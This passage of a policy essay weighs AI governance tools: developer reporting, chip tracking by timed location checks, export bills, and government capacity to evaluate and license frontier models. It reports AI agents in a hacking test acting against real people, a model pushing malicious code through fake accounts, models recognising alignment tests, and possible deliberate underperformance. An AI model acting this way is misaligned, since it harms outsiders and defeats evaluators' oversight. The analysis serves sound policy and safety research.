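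The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but generally not those who report a danger that breaks no EU law. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would protect people who report substantial and specific dangers to public safety, even if no one had broken a law. The bill would cost honest companies little beyond defending against an occasional unfounded lawsuit.

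### Which later restrictions become cheaper

Reports save the most money when a government wants to stop one model without stopping the rest. Suppose officials learn that one of ten frontier training runs is dangerous but can't tell which. They might pause all ten for two months while they investigate. If a pause costs $50 million per run per month, this would cost $1 billion. With good reports, they could pause only the dangerous run for $100 million, saving $900 million. Suppose the reports cost companies $9 million a year, as in the high estimate above, and the office that reads them costs the same. Reporting then pays for itself if there is at least a 2% chance each year that the government will need such an order and issue it. These figures are invented, but the reporting costs are on the high side.

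To restrict a large training run, officials would need to hear about it while it was still in progress. They could do so through the EU's two-week notice or the abandoned federal rule. Under the American state laws, officials mostly receive information at release or after an accident, so these laws would help more with an order to withdraw a model or limit its use inside the company.

Compute reports would also make a general limit on training easier to design. A government that knew the size of every large run could set the limit where it affected three companies instead of thirty, and could estimate what each would lose. Incident reports would help it decide whether it needed a limit, and it could make a particular kind of incident the trigger for one, such as a second escape from a sandbox within a year. A documented series of accidents might make ministers more willing to act and help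 them defend the limit in court.

Reporting is much less useful for enforcing a restriction against people who don't want to comply. A company that trains a model in secret will not file quarterly reports, and a foreign developer with no business in the country may have no duty to. If someone publishes a model's weights, reporting it does not recover them. Reports from known developers also cannot show that nobody else is training models, which rival governments would want to know before agreeing to an international limit. To find a developer that does not report, a government would have to look for its chips.

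## Tracking where AI chips are

A developer that hides a training run still needs thousands of chips. They take up space, draw a great deal of electricity and come from a few factories, so officials have a better chance of finding them than of finding a copied file. A government could follow chips in four ways:

- Sales and ownership records list each chip's serial number, owner and declared location.
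- Location verification shows roughly where a chip is.
- On-chip monitoring shows what a chip computes, for example whether it is training a model or only running one.
- Remote disabling lets someone switch a chip off, or limit what it can do, from a distance.

Records and location checks only provide information. Monitoring also only provides information if owners can run whatever they like, but it becomes a restriction if the chip will run only approved programs. Remote disabling becomes a restriction when someone uses it, and a chip that won't work outside a permitted country restricts its owner from the day of sale. People often fail to distinguish measures that provide information from measures that restrict use. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, for instance, discusses methods that show where a chip is alongside methods that limit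 where it can run.

### Records and spot checks

Ordinary trade records already provide a good deal of evidence about where chips go. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, notes that smuggling would explain the gap. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three likely routes for restricted chips, including purchases by universities and shipment through Southeast Asia.

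Such work shows that chips are getting past export controls, but not where a particular chip went. To trace individual chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a central register of serial numbers and owners, kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls.

A register would make small spot checks powerful. BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If the owner has diverted a share f of its chips, the chance that n requests include at least one missing chip is

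1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips were missing, 60 requests would give a 95% chance of catching the owner. If 1% were missing, the same chance would require about 300 requests. A company with 100,000 chips could easily handle either number of requests, since data centres already replace chips that fail. The embassies would have more trouble, because they would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip.

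### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification does not require anyone to move or visit the chip. The most promising version measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key. Only that chip can produce a signature that fits the public key.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number as a challenge.
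3. The chip signs the number and returns it.
4. The landmark checks the signature and measures the round-trip time.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's signed reply reaches a landmark 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its message, the round trip was at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to roughly 1,000 km if the whole route is fibre. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 km to the first limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several landmarks can narrow the area further.

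A limit of 1,500 km is often tight enough to be useful. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so, as *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems* explains, a device can appear farther from a server than it is, but not nearer. Officials would have to investigate a slow reply, because it might come from a smuggled chip or from one that is where its owner says it is but on a congested network.

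Officials also have to decide how much delay to allow for. Internet routes are indirect and pass through equipment that slows the signal, so a delay of 10 milliseconds might usually mean a distance of 500 km. If officials rely on that typical figure, they get a more precise estimate, but an owner with a fast private line could pass the check from 900 km away. Using the speed-of-light limit prevents this but gives a less precise estimate.

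The running costs are low. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate from *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works. It puts the cost of the firmware (the basic software on the chip) at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For comparison, AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price per chip, the highest annual estimate for the landmarks would buy about 330 chips.

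That leaves out the cost of following up suspicious results. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the total cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET's researchers compared timed checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks did, according to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with one of the researchers. The researchers still recommend inspections for following up leads.

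### What a location check misses

Timed checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

A chip also has to be running and online to respond to a landmark. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. That is six times Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model. Landmarks could not have detected any of them, because chips in storage can be tracked only through sales and shipping records.

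The most serious gap in location checks is that they don't show who uses a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. A location check would give the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, officials would need the data centre's customer records or some monitoring of what the chip computes.

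Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had smuggled servers to China and set up non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. A timed check would have exposed the replicas because they cannot sign a challenge. A visit can also reveal that an owner has faked a location electronically, so there is good reason to use both methods.

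### Chips sold before the check exists

Avellar and Grunewald think manufacturers could add the check through a firmware update, and engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. But Voltgrid News reports that, according to Nvidia, its chips can prove their identity in the way the check requires only from the Blackwell generation onwards, which excludes the H100 and H200. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also questions whether the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is secure enough. An owner who defeated that protection could remove the check.

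Even a perfect update would not help with chips whose owners refuse to install it, and smugglers would refuse. Starting a year later therefore leaves some chips permanently outside the system.

A rough calculation shows how many. The table starts from Epoch AI's figure of 15 million H100 equivalents for January 2026. It assumes that the world's stock grows at a steady rate through 2027, that nobody retires old chips and that one-fifth of new computing power goes abroad, where a US export rule would cover it:

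| Yearly growth in stock | Added in 2027 (H100 equivalents) | Share sent abroad |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 11 million | 2.3 million |
| 100% | 30 million | 6 million |
| 200% | 90 million | 18 million |

A year's delay would leave at least 2.3 million H100 equivalents uncovered, enough to train more than 20 frontier models at once by Barnett's upper figure. The number of physical chips would be smaller, because each newer chip is equivalent to several H100s.

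This overstates the loss, because most of the chips would go to companies that don't intend to hide them. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 225,000 a year. If location checks prevented a third of that smuggling, delaying them by a year would let another 75,000 chips through, which could be enough to train a frontier model. The one-third figure is a guess, and the researcher Tavenner interviewed says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

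The uncovered chips would not wear out quickly. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which about 0.45% a year had to be replaced because of faults. At that rate, 98% would still work after five years. Companies usually replace chips before they wear out because newer ones are cheaper to run, but a developer in hiding could keep using the old ones, and better algorithms would let it do more with them each year.

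A register could start before any of the technical questions are settled. If a manufacturer records who bought each chip, officials can later ask the buyer to present it, even if the chip never had a location check.

### Keeping production concentrated

Because only a few factories make advanced AI chips, officials could record every chip at the factory. Tracking chips after that is harder, because a chip may pass through a server maker, one of a few large distributors and one of many small resellers before it reaches its user. Nvidia is not liable for a reseller's actions unless Nvidia knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips. CSET therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands.

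If many more countries made advanced chips, a US register would cover a smaller share of them. Preventing that would require controlling the machines that make chips, and the most important suppliers of those machines are not American. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

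This goes well beyond recording chip sales, since it already restricts trade and allied companies would bear much of the cost. Restricting chip sales might even work against it. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, warns that broad export bans push buyers towards Chinese alternatives. Those sales would help Chinese manufacturers pay for the factories that would end the concentration.

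### The bills and the remote-access rule

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The department could choose timed checks, on-site audits or other methods. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until December 2027, which is about the delay assumed in the table.

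Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's deadlines are now longer than in the May 2025 version. Rehman also notes that the committee text requires only "periodic" audits, which might let owners prepare for each visit. The department could fix both problems without another law by acting before the deadline and choosing unannounced inspections.

In December 2026, Congress was preparing to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that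 Scott's approval was the last one needed to add three bills and that negotiators expected to release the full text within days.

| Measure | What it would do or does | Type | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires location or inventory checks for exported AI chips | Mostly information | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | Restriction | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |
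| MATCH Act | Limits sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Restriction | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |
| Remote-access rule | Requires licences for AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Restriction | In force since November 19 |

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of passing. But in 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip bill from the defence bill.

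Location checks do not address remote access, and Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in other countries without importing them. The remote-access rule addresses this gap with a new licence requirement, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the requirement affects data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS can still revise the interim final rule, and a later administration could withdraw it, much as the Trump administration ended compute reporting. The AI Overwatch Act would put limits on remote access into a statute, which would last longer.

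Of the four measures, only the Chip Security Act mainly preserves the option to restrict frontier AI later. The other three already limit who may buy or use the technology, so someone can support tracking chips as a hedge without supporting all four.

### Security holes, trust and surveillance

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

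Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but it gave no starting date. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. At the time, it covered more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the world's stock.

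Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect smuggling but said that no company could stop it alone.

A harder objection is that attackers might exploit any channel that lets an outside server reach a chip. Chinese authorities have publicly questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the tracking bill added to their concerns. Nvidia responded that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors and argued against adding either.

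Transformer replies that a timed check needs neither of them. The chip has to sign a random number, and designers can keep that function separate from almost everything else on the chip. Poorly written firmware could still create a flaw in millions of chips at once, so outside experts should test it before anyone makes the check compulsory. Remote disabling is much more dangerous, because anyone who stole the command could shut down hospitals' and banks' computing as easily as a banned training run. A government can avoid that danger by leaving the feature out and ordering data centres to switch chips off instead.

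CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the concern that foreign customers may still distrust chips that American officials can track. Supporters reply that tracking could let the government allow more exports. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes replacing blanket bans on dozens of countries with conditions that the buyer must meet. A buyer in one of those countries would probably prefer a tracked chip to none. But buyers would benefit only if the government relaxed its bans, and the three bills, as Faisal describes them, don't do so in exchange for tracking. Buyers in countries that already have free access would face an extra requirement and get nothing in return.

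China's own distrust would cost Nvidia less than it might seem. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the latest quarter.

A timed check reveals roughly which city a data-centre chip is in, but nothing about the data on it. The register is more sensitive because a leak would show competitors how much computing power each company owns. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, so that neither BIS nor a chipmaker controls them. Monitoring what chips compute, which starting a register does not require, raises a stronger privacy concern. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats it as a separate problem from location and raises the question of how to design it without enabling unnecessarily broad surveillance.

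### How much tamper resistance to pay for

The check depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If someone extracts the key, a cheap computer near the landmark can respond while the real chip runs in another country. An attacker who takes over a landmark can falsify the timings without touching the chip.

How much protection a location check needs depends on its purpose. Avellar and Grunewald argue that for export enforcement, a check is useful if it catches careless smugglers and raises costs for skilled ones. A ban on dangerous training would need stronger protection, since one hidden cluster might be enough to break it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses adding a secure processor to each chip, which could check location and enforce rules about what the chip computes. That would require new chip designs, and the stronger versions would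 amount to on-chip restrictions. A government could fund research on secure processors now and rely on the cheaper firmware check in the meantime.

Avellar and Grunewald hope that export enforcement will also serve as a trial for international agreements. Enforcement would test the technology, but not whether rivals trust it. China would be unlikely to accept American-run landmark servers as proof. It would also want to check chips inside the United States, which the Chip Security Act does not cover.

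The US government would also need records of those chips if it ever limited training at home. The records should be the easiest to collect, since five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. BIS's abandoned reporting rule would have covered the owners of very large clusters, and Congress could restore that part of the rule without adding new technology to chips.

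## Capacity to evaluate and to license models

Chip records can show who is able to train a frontier model, but someone has to test the finished model to find out what it can do. A government that later wanted to keep dangerous models off the market would also need an office that could decide which models were dangerous. Debates about AI "licensing" often conflate testing models, having a licensing office and its procedures ready, and requiring a licence to train or release a model. These impose very different burdens, and only the licence requirement restricts anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps to evaluation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help write industry standards but says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

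Evaluators run several kinds of test. To measure a dangerous ability, they give the model tasks such as breaking into a practice network, let it use tools, and count how often it succeeds. To check safeguards, they try to trick the model into helping with something its developer forbids. To test alignment, they put the model in a simulated situation where it could deceive people or sabotage their work, and record what it does.

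A licensing office needs all of this and more, because it has to decide every application, while a testing office can choose which models to examine. Suppose an office has two teams that each take 30 days to evaluate a model, so it can handle about 24 models a year. If a new law brings in 40 applications, 16 will still be waiting after a year, and clearing them will take another eight months even if nobody else applies. Meanwhile, officials would have to either approve models they had not tested or hold back harmless ones.

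The legal groundwork also takes time. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule binds anyone. Congress could authorize in advance a faster procedure. It could also specify when a developer becomes entitled to a licence, since a refusal costs the developer far more after a billion-dollar training run than before it.

### How long the existing bodies took to start

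Britain and the United States each went from announcing a government AI body to a first pre-release test in about a year. The UK announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and turned it into an institute that November. By June 2024 the institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The US announced its own institute in November 2023 and signed access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. That autumn the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

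| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2023 | November 2023 | Early 2024 |
| First pre-release test | By June 2024 | Autumn 2024 | Power to compel tests since August 2026 |
| Early funding | £100 million for the taskforce | $10 million for 2024 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory if the Office demands it |

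The funding gap has persisted. *Radical Optionality* puts the UK institute's funding at roughly ten times that of its American counterpart. By 2025 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff. The AI Office had about 125 employees, many of whom worked on other parts of the AI Act.

A year is less than the "years" that Winter and Bullock say it takes to build capacity, but both governments were in a hurry and the developers cooperated. Legal powers took longer. The EU could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT prompted them. According to LawAI, Germany made a commitment in 2024 but did not decide to found its own institute until June 2026.

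If a government waits for an alarming model before building its capacity to evaluate models, even one year is too long. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so the weights of a comparable model could be public before the new testers had finished their first evaluation. A country starting now could move faster than Britain did because it could borrow tests, and perhaps results, from its allies, but it would still have to find the staff.

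Two UK governments have made hiring researchers from frontier companies a performance target for the country's institute. Winter and Bullock also suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. The corps would be cheap to maintain, but many of its members would work for AI developers, which would also need them in an emergency. Some would have to judge their own company's model.

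Testing bodies can also lose capacity after they have built it. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people unconnected to the test, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On October 1 AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation could resume, after staff had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how they design the tests. One of the world's best-funded testers was therefore unable to run some of its most important tests for a month or more. An evaluation office needs secure computers as well as paid staff, and occasional accidents may still interrupt its work.

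### Voluntary access and the 2026 American arrangements

A tester without legal powers can examine only what developers choose to share. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. AISI received a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, but it had no legal power to require access to either model.

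An executive order on June 2, 2026 made the US government's own access to models more formal. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that a classified threshold determines which models qualify, and that the government sees them before any other trusted partner.

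A 30-day preview need not delay anything if the developer would have spent that month on its own final checks. But few people outside the government and the companies know how the framework works. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. The Information reported in early November that it was still unpublished (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

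In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because AISI depends on American companies for nearly all the models it most needs to test.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep the security tests classified but publish the measure of computing power or capability used to decide whether a model needs review. Developers could then at least tell whether the framework applied to them.

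President Trump and the companies added a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". CAISI seems to have changed its name again as a result, since AISI's October post refers to an American "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence".

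On December 3 the White House set deadlines for some of the commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards. That may not matter much if the auditors spend January learning how each company works, but it would if a company picked an auditor comfortable with its existing practices and then argued for standards to match. Because the commitments are voluntary, a bad audit would not by itself stop a release.

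### Is this already licensing?

The June order says that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August, that the United States has ended up with a licensing system anyway. He bases his argument on what happened in the weeks after the order.

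Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's leading models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that OpenAI complied but objected that this arrangement should not become the long-term default. In Conner's view, a request is not really voluntary when the company has just watched the government punish a competitor. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

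A licensing system needs a rule requiring permission to release a model, an official who gives or refuses that permission, and a penalty for releasing one without it. The GPT-5.6 launch involved something close to an official decision, and the action against Anthropic showed what the penalty might be. But no rule made it illegal to release a model without approval.

Just Security, another legal site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a rule without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. This is a good reading of the order, but it does not refute Conner's argument, because the Commerce Department already had export controls and did not need the order.

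People with different politics also support Conner's reading. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), described the order as an involuntary approval system in all but name. Still, the evidence comes from two companies in one summer, and OpenAI's delay lasted only about two weeks. Nobody knows what would happen if a developer refused a request, because no developer is known to have done so.

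"Informal veto" describes the arrangement better than "licensing". An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the standard, demand a decision by a deadline and go to court over a refusal. AI developers currently have none of these protections for a preview under an unpublished framework. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact.

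The United States has therefore gained some ability to restrict models without much of the capacity to do it well. The veto makes a later government more likely to act, but it also increases the expected harm from misuse. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, including over its models' output.

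A statute could reduce both dangers by setting the standard, the deadline and the right of appeal without yet requiring anyone to apply for a licence. This would create real licensing capacity, but it would also make the requirement easier to bring into force, so someone who thinks licensing would be a disaster has reason to oppose even a dormant version.

### What officials can learn from tests

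Better procedures would help little if tests could not tell dangerous models from safe ones. The most informative evidence on this comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report in which it judged the risk of catastrophe from its models to be low. METR examined the report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer never intended.

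Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

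A judgement that a model is safe because it is too weak to do much harm applies only to that model. The next model needs a new judgement, and at some point that judgement will have to rest on the methods that METR doubts. METR's review was also fairly light, since it worked only from Anthropic's own internal report.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to its threshold for automated research since the previous edition. If a government used a company's threshold to trigger a restriction, well-informed people might disagree about whether a model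 had met it, and the company could change the threshold.

METR published this second review on November 5, nearly four months after the date its verdict applies to. METR spent some of that time waiting for Anthropic's report. Even so, officials with a 30-day preview should not expect to match the review's depth.

Measurement becomes harder as models improve. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If a law had required a licence for models with a time horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said whether this model needed one.

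Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that the suspicion changed its behaviour, and a model that suspects a test can still be harmless, but the suspicion makes good behaviour hard to interpret.

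A licensing officer would need to know whether a newer model behaves better in a test because of better training or because it recognises the test. When researchers replayed the July incident with newer Claude models, those models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains the improvement.

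A calculation with invented figures shows how much could depend on the answer. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the test wrongly fails 5% of safe models. The table compares a test that catches most dangerous models with one that most of them recognise and pass:

| | Test catches 80% of dangerous models | Test catches 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 2.3% | 8.6% |
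| Chance that a model that fails is dangerous | 64% | 31% |

With the weaker test, a pass barely lowers the chance from its initial 10%, while a failure still triples it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, similarly recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is a simulation. In their study of the July incident, they found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

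Tests of ability suffer less from this problem. A model that builds a working cyberattack in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test, although a model could hide an ability by failing on purpose. Evaluation is therefore a better basis for stopping a particular model than for certifying that the others are safe. Officials can act on a demonstrated danger, but a system that requires proof of safety before every release depends on the kind of evidence that testers are worst at producing.

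Some of the best evidence of safety becomes available only after release. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, its confidence was based partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. An office that has to decide before release would not have this evidence. It could get some of it through a staged release, in which a few hundred customers use the model for several weeks first, but this would delay access for everyone else.

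### Private evaluators and regulators

Much of the expertise is outside government, so private bodies could do more of the evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their companies, and this assessment became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Private evaluators can pay competitive salaries, and companies may show them things they would not show an official.

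But the companies set the terms. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says it did not change its conclusions. The terms have since improved. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). In the November review Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

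Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, works in a building that also hosts employees of AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. The last objection is the strongest, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The shared building seems a weaker objection, since METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings suggests that social ties have not silenced it.

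Other proposals would give private bodies a legal role in oversight. Under Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and each AI company has to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the government's goals. Under Dean Ball's proposal, developers can choose to meet a private body's standards in exchange for some protection from lawsuits. Several state bills would create "independent verification organisations" to check developers in a similar way.

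Competition between regulators could make oversight more flexible, but also lax. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the grade. AI companies that choose their own regulators would have the same leverage. The government could assign regulators at random or revoke the licences of lenient ones. To identify those, it would have to retest some of the models itself. Winter and Bullock support verification organisations in principle, as an addition to public capacity.

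### Capture, entry barriers and false assurance

A permanent public office has its own weaknesses. It may come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. AISI deliberately recruits from frontier companies, and its staff may hope to return to them. The companies also help to write the rules. In October a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. One critic objected that the bill would override important state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but defended its overall record.

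Regulatory capture does the most damage when an office can grant or refuse something valuable. An agency that only publishes test results can be too lenient with a company, but outsiders with access to the same model can repeat many of the tests and expose its leniency. Outsiders can't easily check whether a licensing office was right to reject an application.

Licences can also protect established companies from competition, as AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns. Suppose an application costs $5 million in staff time and tests. That adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion model, but 10% to the cost of a $50 million one. A start-up with six months of cash left would use up a third of it during a two-month wait. Exempting small developers would solve this only until better algorithms let them build models as capable as those that need a licence. Voluntary testing at public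 expense avoids most of the problem, as long as the government offers it to newcomers too and does not let a few trusted partners use new models months before everyone else.

False assurance can arise even without licensing. If a company advertises that the government has tested its model, customers may think the government has found it safe. Ministers may make the same mistake and decide that they need no further powers. Testers could make a passing result harder to oversell by publishing which tests they ran, how often the model seemed to recognise them as tests, and which dangers they had no time to examine.

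## Emergency powers and the decision to use them

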